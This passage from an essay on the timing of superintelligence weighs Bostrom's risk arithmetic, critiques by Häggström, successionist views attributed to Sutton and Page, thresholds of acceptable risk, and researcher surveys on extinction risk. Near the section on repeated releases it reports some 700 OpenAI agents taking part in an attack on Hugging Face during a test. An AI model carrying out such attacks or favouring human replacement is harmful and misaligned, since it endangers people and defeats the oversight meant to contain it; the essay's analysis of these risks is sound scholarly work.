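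That strength disappears if people discount the future. With a 10 percent chance of a cure and a 3 percent discount rate, the limit is about 7 percent. If life after a launch were also twice as good, the limit would be about 54 percent. Bostrom's defenders can fairly say that many combinations of assumptions permit a large risk, but all of these assumptions are reasonable, and choosing among them moves the limit from 97 percent to 7 without any change in the evidence about AI.

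Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people copy their minds to computers. But the calculation also leaves out bad outcomes. In it, life after a launch has a positive value and immediate death is the worst possible outcome. If a superintelligence, or a small group controlling it, kept people alive in permanent misery, *q*₁ would be negative for them and the acceptable risk would be lower.

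The larger problem is that people might be able to slow ageing without superintelligence, through narrower AI systems or medicine that doesn't use AI. In the surgery comparison, a patient who learns that a drug for his heart disease is in development might be wise to postpone an operation that could kill him.

Bostrom recognises this and works out what would happen if ordinary death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch. The best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if a capable system is already available, the starting risk is 50 percent and the discount rate is the usual 3 percent. At a 1.5 percent discount rate, it is almost 15 years. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 percent.

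But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main tables assume that death rates stay the same until the launch. In reply to readers, he agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far. Slow progress is a fair reason not to count on a breakthrough, but it doesn't justify leaving the possibility out of the average when the same paper gives so much weight to a cure that superintelligence might find.

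### Wanting more than a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, who thinks the companies are acting impermissibly, criticizes Bostrom's paper. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence would probably extend life radically, but objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1 percent. At 58, Häggström has more reason to hurry than the average person under Bostrom's model, but he still objects, partly because he cares about future generations.

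Häggström also thinks Bostrom has made the paper too easy to defend, because Bostrom can make a striking case for speed and, when challenged, say he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He writes that the prospect of the paper falling into policymakers' hands gives him nightmares, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

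Bostrom answered similar complaints online by saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can make progress by examining one part at a time, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but a weaker one of its summary, where he compares superintelligence to surgery and says that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". A hurried reader could easily take that as his overall verdict.

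Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. An old woman who would benefit from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. But he points out that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and might accept an earlier launch to save them. He concludes that these concerns roughly cancel out.

They do cancel out if the only question is whose death comes first. But many parents also care whether their family outlives them. A grandmother who dies of heart disease usually leaves her family behind, and she may die more peacefully for knowing it. A failed AI launch kills her grandchildren with her. Bostrom's model counts each of those deaths but adds nothing for the loss of everyone who would have remembered the dead or carried on what they cared about.

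In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. A launch with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone then counts the same as one that is certain to kill a fifth of humanity, about 1.6 billion people. Hardly anyone would approve the second launch, even though it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom has answered this kind of objection by saying that a lottery can give everyone equal chances and still produce very unequal results, which some people think unfair in itself. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. The first reply explains why the guaranteed deaths might seem worse. The second might help defend a government that declines to ban AI, but it does little to defend a company that builds the system and switches it on.

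Even a modest wish for the world to survive makes the best launch date considerably later. In the earlier case where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy is highest with a launch in 9.4 years. The risk of extinction is then 19 percent, and the average person gets about 910 expected years. If people would give up a tenth of those years to make their families and humanity more likely to survive, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6 percent.

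## Does the answer change if future generations or machine successors count?

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the smaller war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

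Anyone who counts only existing people reaches the answer Parfit rejected. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people and the larger one kills 80 million more, adding about 1 percent to the death toll. But 80 million survivors could rebuild. Parfit pointed out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If nobody survives, the people who might have lived in that time never will, and on the impersonal view their lives count too.

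Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate, based on conservative assumptions, that 10^16 people could live on this planet in the future. That is more than a million for each person now alive.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers how fast technology should advance if future lives count, and begins with what looks like an argument for haste. Advanced technology could support vast numbers of happy people around other stars, so any delay in settling those stars means that some of those people never live. Even if they would all be biological humans, Bostrom estimates the loss at about 100 trillion potential lives for each second of delay.

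However, galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the future is a billion years long and equally good throughout. A ten-year delay would then lose one hundred-millionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 1 percent of the future, or 10 million years. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He therefore advises utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

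His 2026 paper, which favours launching superintelligence fairly soon, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The two papers differ in whose losses they count. If only existing people matter, a ten-year delay uses up a quarter of the 40 years the average person has left, and those who die in the meantime never get the benefits. On the impersonal view, other people are born and enjoy the benefits later, so waiting loses almost nothing.

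Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent. He noted in the 2003 paper that people who count only existing lives have more reason to care about speed, because those alive now gain only if they survive until the technology arrives. But a builder who relies on the 2026 paper has to explain why future generations should not count, a claim Bostrom does not make.

### Doubts about counting the future

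Many people doubt that merely possible people should count. Someone who dies loses the rest of their life, but someone who is never born doesn't exist to lose anything. If missing lives were as bad as deaths, people would also seem to have a strong duty to have as many children as they could, which hardly anyone believes. Defenders of the impersonal view reply that most of us think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in agony. If we count the misery of someone who doesn't exist yet, it is hard to explain why we shouldn't count future happiness too.

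Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and giving future lives partial weight changes the result less than one might expect. If a future life counted for only a thousandth of a present one, 10^16 future lives would still outweigh everyone now alive by more than a thousand to one. The present population would matter more only if the weight fell below about one in a million. To avoid Bostrom's conclusion, a sceptic therefore has to reject adding up lives in this way, or argue that the future population will be much smaller than Bostrom assumes.

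Another doubt is about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers. Häggström calculates that a new AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, if only the living count. With Bostrom's 10^16 future people, the average rises to 10 billion. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume space colonies or minds copied to computers, give trillions of expected deaths even for a probability of 10^−30. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took such calculations literally could never cross one. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven is supposed to outweigh any doubt about God's existence.

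This is a good objection to arguments that depend on tiny probabilities, but it has little force against a builder's own estimate of 10 or 25 percent. It does weaken Bostrom's largest figures, which depend on the uncertain prospect of our descendants settling other galaxies. Häggström now leaves future people out of his case, as an "impractical detour", because he thinks AI could kill everyone alive today by 2030.

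The most damaging objection, which the philosopher David Thorstad has developed, is that humanity may not have a long future to lose. Even if AI goes well, engineered diseases, nuclear war or some unknown technology could end humanity. If these dangers carry a constant extinction risk of one in a thousand a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years. One percentage point of AI risk then shortens humanity's expected future by 10 years, instead of 10 million. Bostrom's figure requires the yearly risk to stay below about one in a billion.

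Defenders can answer that the risk need not be constant. It might be high for a century or two and then fall almost to zero, perhaps because people have spread to other planets. But then the value of the long future depends on getting through the dangerous period, and superintelligence might be what ends that period.

### The impersonal cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. He also expects the existential risk from other technologies to grow. If he is right, even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival has a reason not to wait, because something else could destroy the world before superintelligence arrives.

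Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, built an economic model in 2020 that supports a related argument for growth. In Bostrom's summary, the model describes a "time of perils" in which humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. As in Jones's model, people value survival more as they get richer, so they devote more of their resources to safety. Faster growth can raise short-term risk but still make long-run survival more likely, because it ends this dangerous period sooner.

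Some invented numbers show how this could happen. If the dangerous period lasts 200 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity has about an 82 percent chance of surviving it. If faster growth cuts the period to 100 years but raises the yearly risk to 0.15 percent, the chance improves to about 86 percent.

Aschenbrenner's model is a reason to be cautious about slowing growth in general. It is a weaker reason to hurry with superintelligence, which would bring a large extinction risk of its own. The model also assumes that a richer society will choose to buy more safety, and AI companies in a race may not make the same choice.

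The two kinds of risk can be weighed against each other. Bostrom's paper mentions a simple model by Binder (2021) that does this. Suppose again that the risk from a launch starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Other dangers carry an extinction risk of *b* a year until the launch, and a successful launch ends them completely. The chance that humanity survives with a launch after *t* years is then

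*S*(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9^*t*)

The first factor falls as other dangers accumulate, and the second rises as research makes AI safer. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would lower the first factor by the same proportion as it raised the second. The table compares the results with Bostrom's own answer for existing people, using the same starting risk and rate of research:

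| What counts | Other extinction risk per year | Best delay | AI risk at launch | People now alive who die first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years of existing people | Not included | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| Humanity's survival | 1% | 17 years | 9% | 34% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 61% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.01% | 59 years | 0.1% | 77% |

Counting future generations therefore favours a much longer wait in this example, even on the assumption that superintelligence would remove every other danger. The extinction risk from those other dangers would have to reach about 2.4 percent a year before the best delay fell to 9.4 years. At that rate, humanity would have a roughly even chance of dying out within 30 years even without AI, and few people think the risk is that high.

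The last column shows how the longer wait would harm people alive today. If other dangers are 0.1 percent a year, three in five people now living would die before the launch, including nearly everyone who is now old. The interests of present and future generations therefore conflict, and a builder who wants to save the people now dying of disease is not being irrational. But he can't also claim to be acting for humanity's long-term future if a slower approach would make that future safer.

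### What Sutton and Page have said

Bostrom's argument doesn't require the people of the future to be human, and his largest estimates include minds that run on computers. Some people in the AI industry go further and think that human extinction need not be a loss if machines carry on. Critics and supporters often call this view successionism.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has publicly defended a version of it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons to think that AI systems or technologically augmented humans will inevitably take over from ordinary people: no government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources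 and power over time.

These four predictions, even if they are all right, give no reason to welcome the change, and Sutton said the outcome could be good or bad. He welcomes it because he sees the shift from living things that reproduce to intelligent beings that design one another as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars. He also said that people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

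Sutton has also said that human extinction might be acceptable. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, he responded to a question about AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity by saying that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK". Quotations of his views often leave out that large condition. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes a blunter remark, in which he imagines AI systems killing everyone and asks, "is it so bad?"

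Larry Page of Google may hold a similar view, but all the evidence is second-hand. Musk told a court that Page, at a meeting in 2015, accepted human extinction and called him a "speciesist" (someone who unfairly favours his own species), according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

Other accounts of the quarrel are milder. In one that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. According to the *Journal* essay, Max Tegmark recalls in his book that Page called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Together these accounts are fairly good evidence that Page welcomed such minds and used the insult. Musk is the only source for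 the claim that Page accepted extinction outright.

### How common the view is

The *Journal* essay called successionism a "niche position." Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told its author that few people hold the belief but that those who do are very influential. He had often heard such ideas from AI researchers at dinners and parties.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he would be content if humans did not survive, because AI systems trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Others hoped to merge with machines, which would preserve some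 version of humanity.

Vox concluded that the view is not fringe, but an event on this topic attracts people who hold it. Attending also doesn't prove agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. These reports show that some people inside the leading companies would accept human extinction, but not what share would.

They are not a reason to attribute the view to the companies' leaders. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the statement calling for a global effort to reduce the risk of extinction, and Musk took humanity's side against Page. Vox reports that Altman once told Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement for accelerating AI, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that is a boast about speed and not evidence that he wants people replaced. Musk sounded more resigned than approving in June 2025 when, according to *Making Sense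 of the Death Race*, he said that even if AI turned out not to be good for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it.

### The successor argument

The reasoning behind successionism has four steps:

1. A life is valuable because of what happens in a mind, such as happiness, understanding and love. The mind's species does not matter in itself.
2. Machines could have minds of this kind.
3. Machine minds could be far more numerous than human ones, and could have better lives.
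4. A future in which machines replaced people could therefore be as good as a human future, or better.

At the New York symposium he organised, Dan Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, rejects judging humanity's worth from a cosmic vantage point. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This is a fair reply to anyone who speaks for the universe, which has no preferences. But it does not refute the first step, since a conscious machine would presumably be valuable to itself too. A stronger reply is that two beings can be equally valuable without being interchangeable. For example, parents who agree that other children matter as much as their own would not accept a stranger's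 child as a replacement.

The second step is uncertain because nobody knows whether machines can be conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that present AI systems have nothing like them. Any sufficiently intelligent system may be conscious, or consciousness may require a particular kind of information processing that a superintelligence could do without. In the second case, machines might fill the galaxy with factories and computers with nobody there to enjoy them.

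Successionists should find this especially worrying, because such a future would be worthless by their own standards. Bostrom's arithmetic also implies that if a vast machine civilisation is at stake, even a small improvement in the chance that its members are conscious would justify a very long delay to study the question. A successionist who takes this argument seriously therefore has little reason to race.

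### What an uncontrolled successor would value

Even a conscious successor might care about nothing that people would recognise as worthwhile. Alexander describes two extremes. In the first, AI systems resemble wiser humans, with art, philosophy and political quarrels of their own. In the second, a single unconscious system kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It studies physics only to make more paperclips, and it destroys all records of human history for their atoms. He expects something between the two.

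Some human interests, such as science, would probably survive in almost any intelligent system because nearly every goal requires some science, but others may not. Alexander suspects that music is an accidental by-product of how the human brain works, and that a system trained ruthlessly for one purpose might lose it. He is also unsure whether a society of AI systems would consist of separate individuals, and he does not expect people and AI systems to merge by default. For about ten years, teams of a human and a computer could beat a computer playing alone at chess, but the human no longer adds anything.

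Sutton's comparison with children does not remove these worries. Patel pointed out in the interview that kinship alone is not reassuring, because people would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis even though they were human. He suggested raising AI systems as parents raise children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, and expected the next generation's values to look strange to the previous one. That is true of human children too, but they inherit human brains and grow up among people, which an AI system may not do.

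The extinction that builders warn about would usually result from losing control of a misaligned system. Such a system is among the least likely to make a good successor, because its builders failed to give it the goals they intended. Successionism is therefore no excuse for neglecting alignment, since, as Alexander concludes, building a successor worth trusting takes the same work as building an AI that people can trust with decisions about humanity's future.

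Counting machine successors also changes the impersonal calculation less than supporters of the idea might hope. Suppose a launch has a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction, and the machines left behind have a one-in-ten chance of creating a future as good as the one humans would have had. If their future is otherwise worthless, the expected loss falls only from 20 percent of the human future's value to 18 percent. The loss would be negligible only if we were almost certain that the machines would be conscious and live well.

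### The people whom machines would replace

However good machine successors or their future might be, people have a right not to be killed to make way for them. Alexander imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than we are, and have hopes and dreams. He guesses that even Page would want humanity to defend itself, and he doesn't think this would be prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists who wanted to wipe them out.

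Sutton objects to controlling AI systems on moral grounds and has argued that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* This is a serious concern if such systems can suffer or have interests. But it is a better argument against creating minds that people would have to enslave than for letting them kill people.

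Replacement without killing would be a different matter. Over many generations, people might choose to have fewer children, or to change themselves until their descendants were no longer human in the present sense. One could still regret that outcome, even though nobody had been killed to bring it about. Sutton told Patel that any such change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and an AI takeover would violate that condition.

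## How small would the risk have to be, and does anyone know how large it is?

The fear that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere dates from 1942, early in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

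Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin examined the question more fully in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They called the ratio of losses to gains a safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone thought plausible, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The factor fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce. They also expected a further kind of energy loss to widen that margin.

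They ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. They wrote this a year after the first test, so the people who approved the test in July 1945 had relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that "further research is needed", and released it. The parallel is limited because the physicists could list the ways in which hot air gains and loses energy and choose a pessimistic value for each, whereas nobody has an equation like that for AI.

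### Three in a million

The physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, would reportedly have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote this in 1959 after interviewing him. In her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

Buck's article is weak evidence that anyone applied a limit of three in a million. It appeared some seventeen years after the events. Compton's 1956 memoir describes his alarm but gives no such figure, and Bethe later rejected the idea that ignition had ever been a real probability. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of energies, not a probability.

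Even a physicist who wanted to apply it would have had trouble, for a reason that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a calculation shows that disaster is impossible, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it does. The risk of disaster is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, and all of it comes from the possible mistake. Nuclear physicists have made such mistakes. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in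 the bomb would hardly react.

### Limits for AI

Häggström starts with an easier case, in which a taxi driver offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. This would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but would accept a manoeuvre with a vanishingly small chance of a crash. The highest acceptable risk must therefore lie somewhere in between, and it depends on what the passenger would gain.

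In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed that each person name the highest extinction risk they would accept before calling a halt to AI. He called this number the "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, and put his own at 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope of AI protecting people from them is worth a 2 percent risk.

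The argument can be made exact. Let *b* be the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, *s* the share of that danger that AI would remove, and *p* the chance that AI itself destroys humanity. Building AI makes survival more likely if

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*(1 − *s*)) > 1 − *b*

If other dangers amount to 4 percent and AI would halve them, the highest acceptable *p* is about 2 percent, which matches Aaronson's number. The limit falls to 0.5 percent if other dangers amount to 1 percent, and rises to about 11 percent if they amount to 20 percent. It therefore depends on guesses about how large the other dangers are and how much AI would reduce them. The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting.

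Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk against OpenAI, wants a much lower limit. He said in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He thought people would accept something closer to "1 in 100 million per year", and that nothing the chief executives or other experts had said suggested the risk was close to that low. He could not put this to the jury because the judge barred him from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios at the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

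Regulators of other technologies reason in a similar way to Russell, whose limit may look impossibly strict. Under a safety goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a nuclear power plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' ordinary risk of dying quickly in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows a plant to add about 5 in 10 million a year. The Commission wrote the goal for accidents that kill some of the people who live nearby. It gives no special weight to human extinction, so applying it to that risk is, if anything, lenient.

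Multiplying each limit by the world's 8 billion people gives an average number of deaths, as in Häggström's calculation that a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000:

| Limit | What it covers | Average deaths if everyone is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2% | AI development as a whole | 160 million |
| Attributed to Compton, 3 in a million | One bomb test | 24,000 |
| Häggström's example, 1 in a million | One AI system | 8,000 |
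| Nuclear safety goal, 5 in 10 million a year | One plant | 4,000 a year |
| Russell, 1 in 100 million a year | AI as a whole | 80 a year |

Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths very seriously but does not treat them as decisive, because the calculation comes close to Pascal's wager. He declines to name his own Faust parameter but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

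The average also does not measure benefits. About 170,000 people now die each day, which is 8,000 every 68 minutes and 160 million in about two years and seven months. Anyone who was sure that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, and who counted extinction as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths, could accept a 2 percent risk to get it three years earlier. Bostrom's 97 percent threshold comes from the same kind of reasoning. Russell's comparison with asteroids leaves out these benefits, and he would need to defend that omission to a person who is dying now.

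### One release after another

Aaronson's 2 percent applies to AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to one product at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one OpenAI model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which is 82 percent after 10 releases, 49 percent after 35 and 13 percent after 100. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

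But the risks are probably not independent, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models could all share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that today's alignment methods are fundamentally inadequate, in which case each release has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, there is no danger. The first release then carries a 2 percent risk, as before. After 35 releases, however, the total risk is about 10 percent instead of 51, because there is a 90 percent chance that the methods work and every release is safe.

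In this example, survival is also evidence of safety. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the methods are inadequate falls from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent, and the risk from the next release falls to about 0.2 percent. But this assumes that all ten releases were equally dangerous. Newer models are more capable, so a dangerous release could still come after years of safe ones.

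Testing and the combined effects of many AI systems could also raise the total. Many systems acting together might be more dangerous than any one alone, as when some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack happened during a test, so a limit covering only releases would not have applied to it. A useful limit has to cover everything companies train, test and sell, and it has to apply to the industry as a whole. If it applied to each company separately, ten companies could each stay within a 2 percent limit and together expose the world to a risk of up to 18 percent.

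### Surveys of AI researchers

A limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether the risk is below it. The most quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its general question, the group asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a date. This includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

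*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median answer to the general question was 5 percent. About 68 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

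AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the details. The researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

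This is good evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among published AI researchers, not just a few employees who have spoken out. It is less clear that the typical researcher would say 10 percent, because only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. On the other hand, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

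The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 some respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice that of the general question. If both groups held the same views, the narrower question should not have produced the higher figure, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such a catastrophe. Scientists made a similar mistake about timing in the newest survey. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the automation of every *occupation* the same chance only by 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

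According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey objected that the framing of the question promotes a certain view of AI. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent, answering in their own words, named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation.

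### From disempowerment to extinction

Journalists and campaigners often leave out part of the question when they report the answer. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the median researcher sees something like a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". The respondents gave that figure for extinction *or* permanent disempowerment. Journalists and campaigners also shorten time spans. Hubinger gave his figure of over 10 percent for the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed that to "this decade", which has little more than three years left.

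The risk of extinction could be much smaller than the risk of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply the death of everyone. People live all over the world, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and whatever destroyed global institutions would also need a way to kill the survivors. The probability of extinction from a given AI disaster is therefore the probability of the disaster multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. If the disaster has a probability of 20 percent and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody would survive it, the risk of extinction is 2 percent.

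This correction matters when comparing a survey answer with a limit on extinction risk, but less when deciding whether the gamble is acceptable, because most people would regard the deaths of several billion, or the permanent loss of human freedom, as a disaster that no company may risk lightly. AI might also kill everyone directly, without civilisation collapsing first.

Repetition can make a figure look better established than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human experts. These answers should not count as 241 further opinions, because developers train language models on huge quantities of published text, and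 the models have probably picked up the number from people.

### Experts and superforecasters

Experts in AI are not necessarily good forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, compares them with superforecasters, people who predicted political and economic events with unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but neither changed its estimates much.

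Aaronson's limit would require a halt if the experts are right, but not if the superforecasters are. Both groups' estimates are far above Russell's limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread over 78 years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, nearly 5,000 times the risk he thinks people would accept.

The superforecasters earned their record on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so it is a weak reason to prefer their estimates of this risk. They have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but two companies' systems did so in July 2025. The experts were closer, which is slight evidence for their view of AI, though predicting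 AI's progress in mathematics is very different from predicting extinction.

The superforecasters have since changed their forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 their median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. They were also slightly more worried than the experts about moderate disasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent.

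The same survey asked for the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

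The 10 percent in the bottom row is close to the AI Impacts median, but the two figures measure different things. Forecasting Research Institute counted a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves seven billion alive, which most respondents to AI Impacts would presumably not call extinction. It did not count a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, but AI Impacts did. The forecasts do suggest that speed itself is dangerous, since optimists and pessimists on the panel both reasoned that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before a disaster on this scale, though this would help only if the accidents came early enough.

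### Are the numbers more than guesses?

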